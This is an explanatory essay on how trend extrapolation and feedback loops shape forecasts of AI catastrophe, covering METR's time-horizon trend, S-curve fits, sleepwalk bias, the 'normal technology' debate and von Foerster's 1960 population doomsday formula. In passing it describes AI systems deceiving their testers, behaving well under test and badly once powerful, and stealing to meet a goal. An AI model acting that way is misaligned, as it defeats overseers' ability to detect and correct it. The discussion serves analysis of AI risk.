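# Trend Extrapolation and Feedback in Forecasts of AI Catastrophe

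## What is trend extrapolation, and what does modelling feedback add?

Trend extrapolation is a forecasting method that measures how fast something has grown and assumes it will keep growing in the same way, without modelling what causes the growth or what might limit it. Many arguments that artificial intelligence could lead to a catastrophe use this method. They assume that the capabilities of AI systems, the share of work they do, or the job losses they cause will keep rising until people lose control of the systems or the economy stops working. Critics object that such forecasts leave out how markets, institutions and physical limits counteract these trends. Defenders reply that these effects may come too late or be too weak, and that some of the omitted effects would bring the danger closer.

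The critics want something closer to a constrained scenario model, a forecast or story in which growth depends on modelled limits and on how people, firms and governments react. For example, if an eight-year-old is 1.28 metres tall and grows six centimetres a year, extrapolation predicts a height of 3.20 metres at forty. A doctor who knows that growth stops after puberty is using a simple constrained model and gets a far better answer, though this knowledge hardly matters when predicting the child's height next year.

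### Why forecasters extrapolate

J. Scott Armstrong (2001), in *Extrapolation for Time-Series and Cross-Sectional Data*, defines pure extrapolation as forecasting that uses only past values of the thing being forecast. This makes it inexpensive and leaves little room for the forecaster's hopes or fears to influence the result. Armstrong recommends it when the situation is stable, the forecaster knows little about it, or experts are likely to be biased. Simple versions also do well in tests. Armstrong counted 32 studies that compared exponential smoothing (a running average that gives recent data the most weight) with more complicated methods. The complicated methods did better in five, worse in nine and no differently in the other 18.

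Trend extrapolation has a good record mostly at short range. Fye and colleagues (2013) compared old technology forecasts with what happened and found that quantitative methods beat qualitative ones and short-range forecasts beat long-range ones. Armstrong advises forecasters to damp (shrink) a trend more heavily the further ahead they look. To show what can happen otherwise, Armstrong quotes Mark Twain's satirical calculation that because the lower Mississippi had shortened by 242 miles in 176 years, it would be a mile and three-quarters long in another 742 years.

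In AI, the best-known trend comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that measures AI systems' time horizons. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long a skilled human needs. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time at about 196 days since 2019, and shorter since 2023. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that continuing the long-run trend gave a horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of 2026. By February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. That figure is rough because METR has few very long tasks, but the extrapolation seems to have been too low.

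In 1981, a forecaster who extended the recent trend in American petrol prices would have wrongly predicted years of steep rises. Armstrong attributes the earlier rise to collusion among oil producers, which economists expected to break down as members cheated. A forecast that prices would return in a straight line to their long-run trend by 1987 would have performed well through 1997. Armstrong constructed this forecast afterwards, which weakens the example, though the economist Julian Simon had publicly predicted in 1981 that resource prices would fall.

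*Causal Forces* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1993) gives broader evidence for the same point. It looked at series where the known causes pushed against the recent trend, and forecast no change instead of extending the trend. Compared with a standard extrapolation, this cut the typical error by 17% at short range and 43% at long range. So causal knowledge helps, most of all over the long spans that matter in arguments about catastrophe. But the rule requires the forecaster to know which way the causes push, and with AI that is a large part of the dispute.

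### Feedback and delay

Feedback is the name for causes that depend on the thing they affect. Negative feedback is an effect of a change that works against the change. A thermostat is the usual household example: the room cools, the furnace comes on, the room warms. Prices work in a similar way, since a scarcity of coffee makes coffee dearer and some people then drink less of it. Positive feedback is an effect that strengthens the change. A messaging app with more users gives others more reason to join, which brings in more users. ("Positive" carries no approval here. A bank run is positive feedback too.)

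Most real systems contain both kinds of loop. *A Brief Visit to the Systems Zoo* (2009), a chapter of Donella Meadows's textbook *Thinking in Systems*, uses world population as an example. In 2007 there were about 21 births and 9 deaths a year for every 1,000 people. Births, which add future parents, outnumbered deaths, so the population grew. If fertility falls until births equal deaths, growth stops because the birth loop no longer dominates the death loop. Someone who studies only the past population trend has no way to foresee that change.

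Negative feedback can also be too weak to work. On a very cold night, a small furnace in a leaky house runs at full power while the room gets colder. There is also always a delay between a harm's growth and the moment a response to it takes effect. In Nonprofit Quarterly's *Places to Intervene in a System*, Meadows describes a shower in an old London hotel that took at least a minute to respond to the tap. Anyone who keeps turning the tap until the water feels right will get scalding water, then freezing water. Running past a safe or sustainable level because the response arrived late is called overshoot.

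The feedback at issue in AI forecasts comes through several channels:

- Market feedback works through prices and profits, as when a shortage of electricity makes a new data centre too expensive to be worth building.
- Institutional feedback works through laws, courts, regulators and company rules, as when an accident leads a government to restrict the product that caused it.
- Physical feedback works through limits on materials, energy and time, as when chips sit idle because nobody has yet built the power station to run them.

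The last question Meadows suggests asking about any model is "What is driving the driving factors?" A forecaster who simply extends a trend doesn't ask this question. *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies*, a chapter of a US National Academies report, similarly cautions that extrapolating a historical trend may stop giving meaningful forecasts if the forces behind the trend change substantially.

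### Three growth curves

Write x for the quantity, t for time and dx/dt for the speed at which x grows. Exponential growth follows

dx/dt = rx

where r is a constant growth rate. The bigger x is, the faster it grows, and it doubles in equal stretches of time (about 0.69/r each). This is positive feedback with nothing to oppose it.

Logistic growth adds a brake:

dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K)

Here K is a ceiling. While x is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. As x nears K, the bracket shrinks to zero and growth stops. The curve is S-shaped (a sigmoid), and growth is fastest at its turning point, where x is half of K. Because the bracket depends on the current size of x, x approaches K without passing it. If the bracket depends instead on the size x had some time ago, x can overshoot K and then fall back.

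Hyperbolic growth has stronger positive feedback:

dx/dt = ax²

with a another constant. Each doubling now takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the second takes six months and the third three months, and the whole endless series is over after two years, when x becomes infinite. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the date marks a point by which the equation must have stopped being true. This is one kind of superexponential growth, which means any growth whose doubling time keeps shrinking. A ceiling term takes the infinity away again, as *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model* shows for a population formula from 1960.

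Suppose x starts at 1 and doubles once per period while it is small. The table compares exponential growth with logistic growth under two ceilings.

| Doubling periods | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Logistic, ceiling 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31.0 | 31.9 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 929 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 7,662 |

After five periods, x has grown about thirtyfold and the three columns agree to within about 3%. Few measurements of technology are precise enough to detect a difference that small. METR's estimate of the doubling time, for example, had an interval of 162 to 223 days. After fifteen periods, the exponential figure is more than thirty times the figure under the lower ceiling.

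### Why early data cannot settle the ceiling

Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that early data carry a lot of information about the growth rate r and very little about the brake. In their extreme example, the brake does not engage until x reaches half its ceiling. Growth is exactly exponential until then, so even infinitely many perfect measurements from that period would leave the ceiling unknown. An ordinary logistic brake engages from the start, so three perfect measurements would be enough to determine the curve, but a little noise makes the fit unreliable. In *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, Cook (2025) found that a fit to points from before the turning point may fail or give very wide error ranges.

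*The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* shows that, for epidemics and products that spread by imitation, forecasters can't expect to predict the final total until at least about two-thirds of the way to the moment of fastest spread. In the example with the ceiling of 1,000, that point falls between the sixth and seventh periods, when x is only about 90.

People who fit an S-curve too early also tend to place its turning point near the present. When Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic and refitted a logistic curve as the cases came in, the estimated turning point stayed close to the date of the latest fit until the real turning point arrived. They also cite a July 2020 paper that forecast a COVID-19 peak in late October of that year and a total of 14.12 million infections worldwide. By 2021 the count was at least ten times that.

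This bears directly on a dispute about METR's trend. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's data in February 2026 and got a turning point of 6 June 2025, already in the past. Their curve fitted the data more closely than METR's exponential, although they grant that the two are not directly comparable. They say that data alone cannot rule out either curve, and that they meant to show how fragile exponential forecasts are. They succeeded in that, but their fit is weak evidence of an actual plateau, because premature S-curve fits tend to produce a turning point close to the present anyway.

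Later results also counted against the analysis. The next model released rose above the curve, as Scott Alexander recounts in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the plot and did not dispute its exponential growth up to the last point, in May 2026. Alexander compares the episode with the International Energy Agency's forecasts of solar power, which repeatedly showed growth levelling off. According to strategy+business' *Why Don't We Anticipate Hockey Sticks?*, those forecasts had lagged behind real growth for 15 years running.

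None of this shows that the exponential will continue. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defends the exponential fit by pointing out that no slowdown has appeared, but the early part of a logistic curve would not show one either. METR also warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so a slowdown beyond that point would be hard to detect.

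Ge and colleagues' more interesting argument does not depend on the fit. They prove that if capability is the product of several technologies, each with its own S-curve, it keeps climbing steeply until the last curve starts to level off, and then flattens too. On their account, scaling up language models supplied one such curve, and training models to reason step by step, which began with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, supplied the next. Alexander describes air-speed records similarly: successive kinds of engine each hit a limit, until nobody would pay for another. Anyone who extrapolates the AI trend is therefore betting that new breakthroughs will keep arriving on time, as they have so far.

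Alexander suggests that someone with no model of the process should assume a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. For a trend that began in 2019, this gives a median estimate of seven more years and a 22% chance that it ends within two. These figures assume a particular probability distribution, and Alexander wonders what that distribution could mean for AI. Like Armstrong, Alexander would prefer forecasters to understand what is producing the trend.

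### Predictions, conditional forecasts, warnings and scenarios

Two people who agree on the curve can still misunderstand each other about whether it is meant as a prediction, a conditional forecast, a warning or an illustrative scenario. Suppose someone has left a bath running. One person could make all four kinds of statement about it without contradiction. "It won't overflow, because somebody will notice" is a prediction, which states what the speaker expects to happen. "If nobody touches the tap, the water reaches the rim in ten minutes" is a conditional forecast, which holds only under a stated assumption. "It will overflow unless you turn off the tap" is a warning, which the speaker gives in the hope of preventing the flood. An illustrative scenario is a story, perhaps about water coming through the ceiling while the neighbours are away, which people tell to find out what they would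 have to do.

Climate scientists distinguish predictions from projections. The IPCC (2018), the United Nations' climate panel, reserves "prediction" for an estimate of how the climate will actually develop and uses "projection" for a result that depends on assumed emissions. Meereisportal, a German site about sea ice, calls projections "if X, then Y" statements. The baseline scenarios of the IPCC (2014) assume no climate policy beyond what governments have already enacted or planned, and the panel says they are not intended as predictions. A projection can still become a forecast if someone calls it "most likely", according to the IPCC's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*.

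Whether a forecast was mistaken depends on whether it is treated as a prediction or a warning. If a bath never overflows, a person who predicted a flood was wrong, but a person who warned of one may have been right and may have prevented it. People who give warnings can therefore claim any quiet outcome as a success. Checking that claim requires a model of the bath to work out what would have happened if the tap had been left on. Similarly, readers will judge AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025, differently depending on whether they treat it as a prediction or a warning.

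Publishing a trend line can also change behaviour that the trend line doesn't model. METR's plot leaves out politics, but Nguyen and Fithian report that it helped prompt calls to slow AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders. If governments did impose a slowdown and progress fell below the trend, the plot would have failed as a prediction, but it could still have been correct as a conditional forecast of what would happen without a slowdown.

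## Why do critics say AI catastrophe scenarios overstate risk?

Critics often object that AI catastrophe scenarios let AI grow more capable while everyone else carries on as before. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, says this about the world's defences in AI 2027, and others have said it about markets in a 2026 story of economic collapse by the research firm Citrini. The full argument has four steps:

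1. The scenario holds the world's response fixed while AI capability grows.
2. In reality people, firms and governments would respond, and their responses would work against the harm.
3. Those responses would be strong enough and fast enough to matter.
4. So the probability that the scenario states or implies is too high.

A forecast that leaves out negative feedback doesn't necessarily overstate risk, because it may leave out positive feedback as well. Suppose someone estimates how far a wildfire will spread overnight by continuing the day's growth. Firefighters could keep the fire from spreading that far, but the wind that a large fire creates could also push it further. Similarly, suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% without accounting for regulation that would halve it and AI-driven research that would triple it. If the two effects multiply, the corrected figure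 is 15%.

Readers can check whether a scenario holds the response fixed. AI 2027 doesn't do so entirely. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, which also wrote AI 2027, notes that in one version of the story a mediocre system for controlling AI helps humanity survive long enough to muddle through. A conditional forecast may hold the response fixed on purpose, which is a mistake only if someone reads the forecast as a prediction.

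Critics who argue that people's responses would counteract the harm need examples from similar events. In the Flash Crash of 2010, for example, American share prices plunged within minutes, and automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded after the crash by introducing new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too fast. That delay was tolerable only because the market recovered. Critics can show that a response would be fast enough only by comparing the time people need to respond with the time they have before the damage becomes permanent. They also have to estimate the positive feedback before concluding that the probability given to the scenario is too high.

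### Sleepwalk bias

In 2016 the philosopher Stefan Schubert proposed that people tend to underestimate how much others will do to avoid a disaster, which he called sleepwalk bias. His examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to prevent a revolution, forecasts of resource shortages, and the Y2K computer bug. Schubert argued that most such cases could have ended in catastrophe if people had not worked hard to prevent it.

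Schubert suggested two causes: extending a trend is easier than working out how people will act to stop it, and people often fail to distinguish warnings from predictions. Forecasters may even have a reason to blur the two. A warning about what happens if nobody acts is easy to dismiss, because everyone knows that people will take some action. A flat prediction of disaster is more alarming, so it may lead people to prevent the disaster it predicts.

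Schubert presented the bias as one reason to be somewhat less pessimistic, which other reasons might outweigh, and allowed that people can sleepwalk into disasters. People who study existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final) might have overcome the bias or even overcorrected for it. Schubert also thought it would be dangerous to relax, since optimistic predictions can be self-defeating too.

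In a later addition, Schubert wrote that sleepwalking is more likely when people can't see the disaster in time, or can't act once they have seen it. Schubert guessed that people don't distinguish enough between those cases and easier ones, so they generally overestimate sleepwalking but sometimes underestimate it. An AI catastrophe could be one of the hard cases, particularly if a dangerous system hides what it is doing.

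Readers who replied to Schubert objected that a list of averted disasters leaves out those that people foresaw and suffered anyway, and suggested the Second World War, the collapse of major fisheries and climate change as examples. No list can include a case where humanity died out, because only survivors can write one. Some supposed successes are also doubtful. The Cold War ended when the Soviet Union unexpectedly fell apart, which is weak evidence that people can foresee a disaster and avoid it. And if a scare was groundless, the lack of a disaster isn't evidence of how well people respond. Measuring the bias would take a representative sample of past warnings, but Schubert had only a handful of examples. They are a reason to check how a scenario treats people's reactions, but they don't show how much to reduce its probability.

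### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) explains in much more detail what would slow AI down. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote it for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed society profoundly but gradually. They expect AI's largest economic and social effects to take decades.

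Some critics divide the path from AI research to widespread use into stages. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation is the building of products and applications with those methods. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use. Before a hospital can use a new kind of model, for example, a company has to turn it into a product, the hospital has to decide to buy it, and then doctors and nurses have to change how they work.

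Each stage has its own speed limits. Researchers tend to concentrate on popular ideas, as they did when they neglected neural networks for decades, and new methods need expensive hardware. Narayanan and Kapoor rely little on these limits, because they think AI's effects would be gradual even if methods improved arbitrarily fast.

Building AI applications is slow when mistakes can cause serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving produced data that improved the driving further. But developers had to keep real roads safe at every round, and the process took more than two decades. Much of the knowledge inside organisations is also unwritten, so developers may have to repeat such a loop in each industry.

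How fast a technology spreads depends on how quickly people and organisations change their habits. A survey in August 2024 found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours. Electricity's productivity gains took nearly 40 years to appear after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work.

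AI spreads most slowly where its errors can hurt people. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier collected about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most used decades-old statistical techniques. A newer tool from the health software company Epic, built to detect sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), shows why caution makes sense. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is little help in detecting sepsis before the doctor does.

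Narayanan and Kapoor describe negative feedback, in which markets and regulators punish unsafe products. Cruise, a self-driving car company, deployed its cars aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo. They admit that this feedback worked badly for social media, where it is hard to prove that a product caused a particular harm. They expect some uses of AI to be more like cars and others more like social media.

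These criticisms don't rule out a catastrophe. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, and that a reader can consistently accept one without the other. The economic argument is that better AI won't remove the obstacles to diffusion. The safety argument is that people can keep AI under control even without solving alignment, the problem of making a system's goals match what its developers or users intend.

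Part of the safety argument is that organisations test systems on minor jobs before trusting them with important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tries to steal them, its owners will shut it down and redesign it. The harder case is a system that behaves well in tests and badly once it has power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as an engineering problem, and note that developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI to catch deception. That may work, but testing is a form of feedback that relies on an accurate signal, and a deceptive system, unlike the sepsis tool or Cruise's cars, would corrupt that signal.

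The essay is also limited because Narayanan and Kapoor leave out military AI and describe what they consider the median outcome, without giving probabilities. A median gives little information about rare disasters. For example, the median outcome for a house this year is no fire, but people buy insurance because a fire is still possible.

Narayanan and Kapoor do want society to prepare by building what they call resilience, which means acting now to make shocks less likely to cause harm and to limit the harm when it comes. Several of their proposals, including early-warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, would help whatever AI turns out to be. Others, including releasing open models and spreading regulation across competing agencies, would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, harder to control.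 Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour these anyway. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies because a flaw in one widely used model would then affect everyone who depends on it.

### The most aggressive adopters

The AI Futures Project replied that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most conservative users, while the most aggressive ones will set the pace of adoption. Hospitals are slow to buy sepsis software, but many doctors already open ChatGPT. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used it for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It also points to the chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. Its owner took it down briefly, and millions of people kept using it after it was restored.

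Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their guide that having access to AI is different from using it for serious work. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. In an American Medical Association survey, about 12% of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The gap between 12% and 76% suggests the two surveys measured different things.

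Neither figure matters much to the AI Futures Project's main argument. In its scenario, the important adopters are the AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies can use their newest models immediately, with little regulation to stop them, and can use them to speed up the research that produces the next ones. The habits of doctors and lawyers would do little to slow this positive feedback. A forecast of job losses depends on how the average firm behaves, but a catastrophe that starts inside one AI company could happen before most firms had decided whether to adopt AI.

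The reply is strong against the claim that slow diffusion makes us safe, but it still depends on research inside the companies speeding up greatly and the resulting systems gaining power outside them. The AI Futures Project expects a superintelligence to overcome the remaining obstacles, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor say that many limits on AI are external to the systems, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. They concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI automates the work of improving AI, which is called recursive self-improvement.

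Narayanan has since given that concession more prominence. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote, he said the framework is right "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. The 2025 guide had said the framework would hold even then. He still denies that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan announced a new research organisation with the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and plan to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected research papers that AI agents had written. The three also call bottlenecks the "starting point" of analysis. If clinical trials delay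 new medicines, for example, they want to ask how to speed up the trials. That seems sensible, but it means forecasters can't treat today's bottlenecks as permanent, since people who want AI's benefits will be working to remove them.

### Tyler Cowen's demand for a model

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, asked for a formal model of existential risk from AI. On the podcast EconTalk in May 2023, he said that anyone worried about COVID or climate change could point to models and test them against data, but that for AI risk "there isn't a single model done", according to the transcript in *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*. According to EconTalk's description of the episode, which Cowen quoted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he thinks the worriers need a more convincing case and are too willing to give the state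 more power over an uncertain risk.

A model would help, because it would force its author to state how strong each response is and how long it takes. But someone can build one without learning much. One person sent Cowen a simple simulation in which AI systems first become better aligned, then quickly become less aligned once they can deceive their overseers. Cowen reportedly found it interesting but agreed that it wasn't evidence. Its equations weren't based on data, and data about a situation that has never occurred are hard to find. Another respondent imagined asking, ten million years ago, for a tested model of how the descendants of chimpanzees might threaten the descendants of ground sloths. The two lived on different continents, and no trend suggested such a threat.

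Scott Alexander, who helped write the AI Futures Project's reply, raised a different objection in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He accused Cowen of reasoning that because nobody can predict how AI will go, it will be fine. If no model of the danger exists, that is a reason to be uncertain about safety as well as catastrophe. Critics who say society will respond in time usually have no tested model either.

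Cowen had been more worried about COVID in March 2020, when that danger was also uncertain. In a column that month, which the AI Futures Project quotes, he divided opinion into "growthers", who extrapolated from the growth in cases, and "base-raters", who doubted the worst outcomes because the world rarely changes that fast. He wasn't sure who was right but was growing more concerned. The growthers turned out to be right, but this is only one case, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that other scares, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, came to nothing.

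By September 2026 Cowen was asking people worried about AI to make predictions that investors could act on. Matthew Yglesias replied in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (2026) that people with these worries had mostly given optimistic investment advice, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and that the advice had paid off. Nobody could collect the winnings from a bet on human extinction, but the optimistic advice is consistent with their view, since someone who expects AI to become dangerous by becoming powerful should also expect AI companies to prosper first.

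Cowen's own forecast for the economy remains mild. In a May talk reported by Fortune (2026), Cowen said that AI would change most jobs without causing mass unemployment. The talk's description, reproduced in *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), says that "human bottlenecks" will hold annual growth to about 2.5%, up from 2%. Yet in July Cowen signed a statement by economists and AI researchers that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and far faster. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) presents the statement as a call to prepare, and Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) lists Cowen among the signatories. The two positions are compatible if Cowen considers 2.5% growth likely and the transformation possible.

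### Which trend should a forecaster extrapolate?

The critics discussed so far accuse the worriers of extrapolating, but Robin Hanson, another economist at George Mason University, is a critic who extrapolates himself. In a 2023 passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson wrote that if long-run trends in economic growth continue, the world economy will go through a transition lasting about a decade sometime in the next few centuries. After that, it might double every few months, compared with every fifteen years now.

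Hanson accepted that an AI takeover was logically possible but thought it too unlike past experience to deserve much credence. He argued that in the transitions to humans, farming and industry, large parts of the existing world grew together, and no tiny part suddenly wiped out the rest. He also thought a decade would give developers plenty of time to notice misaligned systems through ordinary testing.

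In the forum thread *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand*, one participant described the dispute as one between causal models and trend extrapolation, and argued that extrapolation favours Hanson because predictions of technological disaster have nearly always failed. Another replied, "It all depends on which trends you extrapolate," and added that anyone who works out which trends are fundamental and which follow from them has built a model.

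Hanson's three transitions support very different forecasts depending on which trend is extended. Another participant pointed out that each began with a small group, from a few thousand early humans in East Africa to a few million people in industrial Britain. The other early human species have since died out, and very few hunter-gatherers remain. Extending the growth of the world economy through these transitions gives a boom, but extending the fate of those who were not part of the change gives something much closer to what the worriers fear. Hanson's case for having enough time to test also depends on the estimate of a decade, which should come with very wide error bars because there are only three transitions.

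The record of failed predictions has a similar problem, because people have also wrongly predicted that inventions would improve the world or would hardly change it. When one participant in the thread cited the record, another asked whether anyone had a comprehensive list showing that people are biased towards pessimism about technology, and nobody produced one.

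## What happened to earlier disaster forecasts that left out feedback?

Researchers have re-examined a few famous disaster forecasts closely enough to tell which feedback the forecasters left out and how much the omission mattered. The date that one of them gave for disaster came in November 2026.

### Infinite population in 2026

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a paper in *Science* called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They had fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the previous two thousand years, and the curve goes to infinity on the date in the title.

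Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows a population's growth, which produces the logistic curve. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought humans were different, because people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might get better at feeding and protecting itself. They therefore let the growth rate per person rise with the size of the population. This gives almost exactly the hyperbolic equation, dx/dt = ax², and the fitted solution was

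N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. Each doubling takes about half of the time left. By this formula, as Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, points out, the population would have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates of the actual population.

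| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Error of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 7% too low |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 12% too low |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 6% too low |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 12% too high |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | more than three times too high |

The 1960 forecast of a population doomsday on November 13, 2026 was a good one for three decades. It beat most demographers' projections through the 1970s and 1980s, according to *1960 Science paper predicted human population doomsday on Nov 13, 2026* (2026). The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that its accuracy began to falter only around 1993. The public health expert Harold Dorn had predicted in 1962 that it would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability", as Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published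 In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026) recounts. Dorn was right that the forecast would fail, but it lasted far longer than he expected.

World population growth had changed long before that, peaking at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and then falling. The formula's growth rate was only about 1.5% in 1960, but it kept rising and overtook the real rate in the mid-1970s. The total stayed close to the curve for nearly twenty more years because it had been above the curve, so anyone who watched only the total would have noticed the change a generation late. Later researchers therefore disagree about when the forecast failed. Zaccone and Trachenko (2025), in *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model*, date the change in the pattern of growth to about 1970, while MacEachern uses the date when the actual and predicted totals diverged.

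The loop broke because people stopped using extra resources to have more children, and famine played little part. Women had about five children each in 1960 and now have about 2.2, according to Hart (2026), in *News just in*, and annual births have fallen from 32 to 16 per 1,000 people. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) covers an analysis that found fertility is probably already low enough that the population will eventually shrink. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children".

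A more refined version of the same equation would not have corrected von Foerster's forecast. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives his 1960 formula as an approximation that stops working as the population gets large. But when Zaccone and Trachenko solved the full equation, the population still went to infinity, possibly as early as 2053. It stays finite only if the constant linking growth to population size changes from positive to negative, which in their fit happens around 1970. Von Foerster could not have predicted that change from past data.

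The fitted date also varied between analyses. *Hominid evolution* (2010) estimated a date of about 2040 from data up to 2000, and *End of the world in 2026?* reports a reasonably good fit with a date around 2100. Von Foerster's margin of error was five and a half years either way. He picked 13 November because it fell on a Friday and was his birthday.

The choice of date was a joke, and the paper's subtitle makes the forecast conditional on growth continuing as it had for the previous two thousand years. Time reported in 1960 that von Foerster didn't believe the literal forecast and wanted people to install a "peoplo-stat", a kind of thermostat for population, perhaps by heavily taxing families with more than two children. The paper estimated that holding the population steady would require roughly halving the birth rate. The world's birth rate has since fallen by about that much, with declines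 in countries both with and without strict population policies, so the paper probably contributed little to the change.

In October 2026 the economist Javier Birchenall wrote in *Science* that the equation's failure was a lesson in "the dangers of extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances". Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's “doomsday” equation*, replied that Birchenall had missed the joke. Rocha had discussed von Foerster's paper with him, and took its larger point to be that one can't predict a self-regulating system from past data. Both readings hold up, because the equation failed for roughly the reason Birchenall gives, and the paper's discussion described the feedback that the equation lacked.

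Conditional population forecasts still cause confusion. Zaccone and Trachenko also calculated that the population would halve by 2064 if a crisis suddenly left the Earth able to support only two billion people. That result comes almost entirely from the assumption. After reports that the population was "set to halve", Zaccone had to explain that such scenarios were not certainties, according to IFLScience's *Seen reports that the global population is set to halve by 2064?*.

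Scott Alexander drew a less comforting lesson from the 1960 paper in a 2019 essay, "1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled". Alexander argued that for most of history, more people meant more inventions, which meant more food and so more people, and economic growth accelerated along with the population. Around 1960 the last step failed, because richer societies no longer had more children. AI could replace that step. If AI systems can do research, a company can add researchers by buying more computers, and the discoveries those researchers make can earn the money to buy more.

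Smaller families would not slow this version of the loop, so avoiding the disaster forecast in 1960 offers little reassurance about AI. But Alexander's argument depends on the earlier loop having caused the earlier acceleration. *Does economic history point toward a singularity?* says it would be very surprising if a model with one variable and a few stable constants could describe ten thousand years of growth. The population record gives that doubt some support. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko finds that growth was exponential and very slow at first, then gradually sped up, and became hyperbolic only around 1700.

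### *The Limits to Growth*

A forecaster can include plenty of negative feedback and still predict disaster. In 1972 Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens published *The Limits to Growth* for the Club of Rome, an international group of business people, officials and scholars. The book described World3, a computer model in which population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources all affect one another. *The Limits to Growth* concluded that if growth continued unchanged, it would reach its limits within a hundred years, and population and industry would then probably decline suddenly.

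In the model's standard run, industry reinvests part of its output, so it grows faster and faster. As the richest mines run out, industry has to put more of its capital into extraction, which leaves less for replacing worn-out machines. Eventually machines wear out faster than industry can replace them. Output then falls, food and medical care fall with it, and later the population does too.

The modellers assumed enough resources for 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. If use grows by 4% a year, that supply lasts only about 60 years, and doubling it adds just 16 more. When they doubled the supply in the model, industry grew for longer and pollution caused the collapse instead.

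The model overshoots because of delays. Pollutants can take years to reach the food supply, and a population keeps growing for decades after families shrink, because the many children already born grow up and have children of their own. In one run, people began stabilising population and industry in 1975, and the model settled into a steady state. In another, they adopted the same policies in 2000, which was too late to sustain a steady state.

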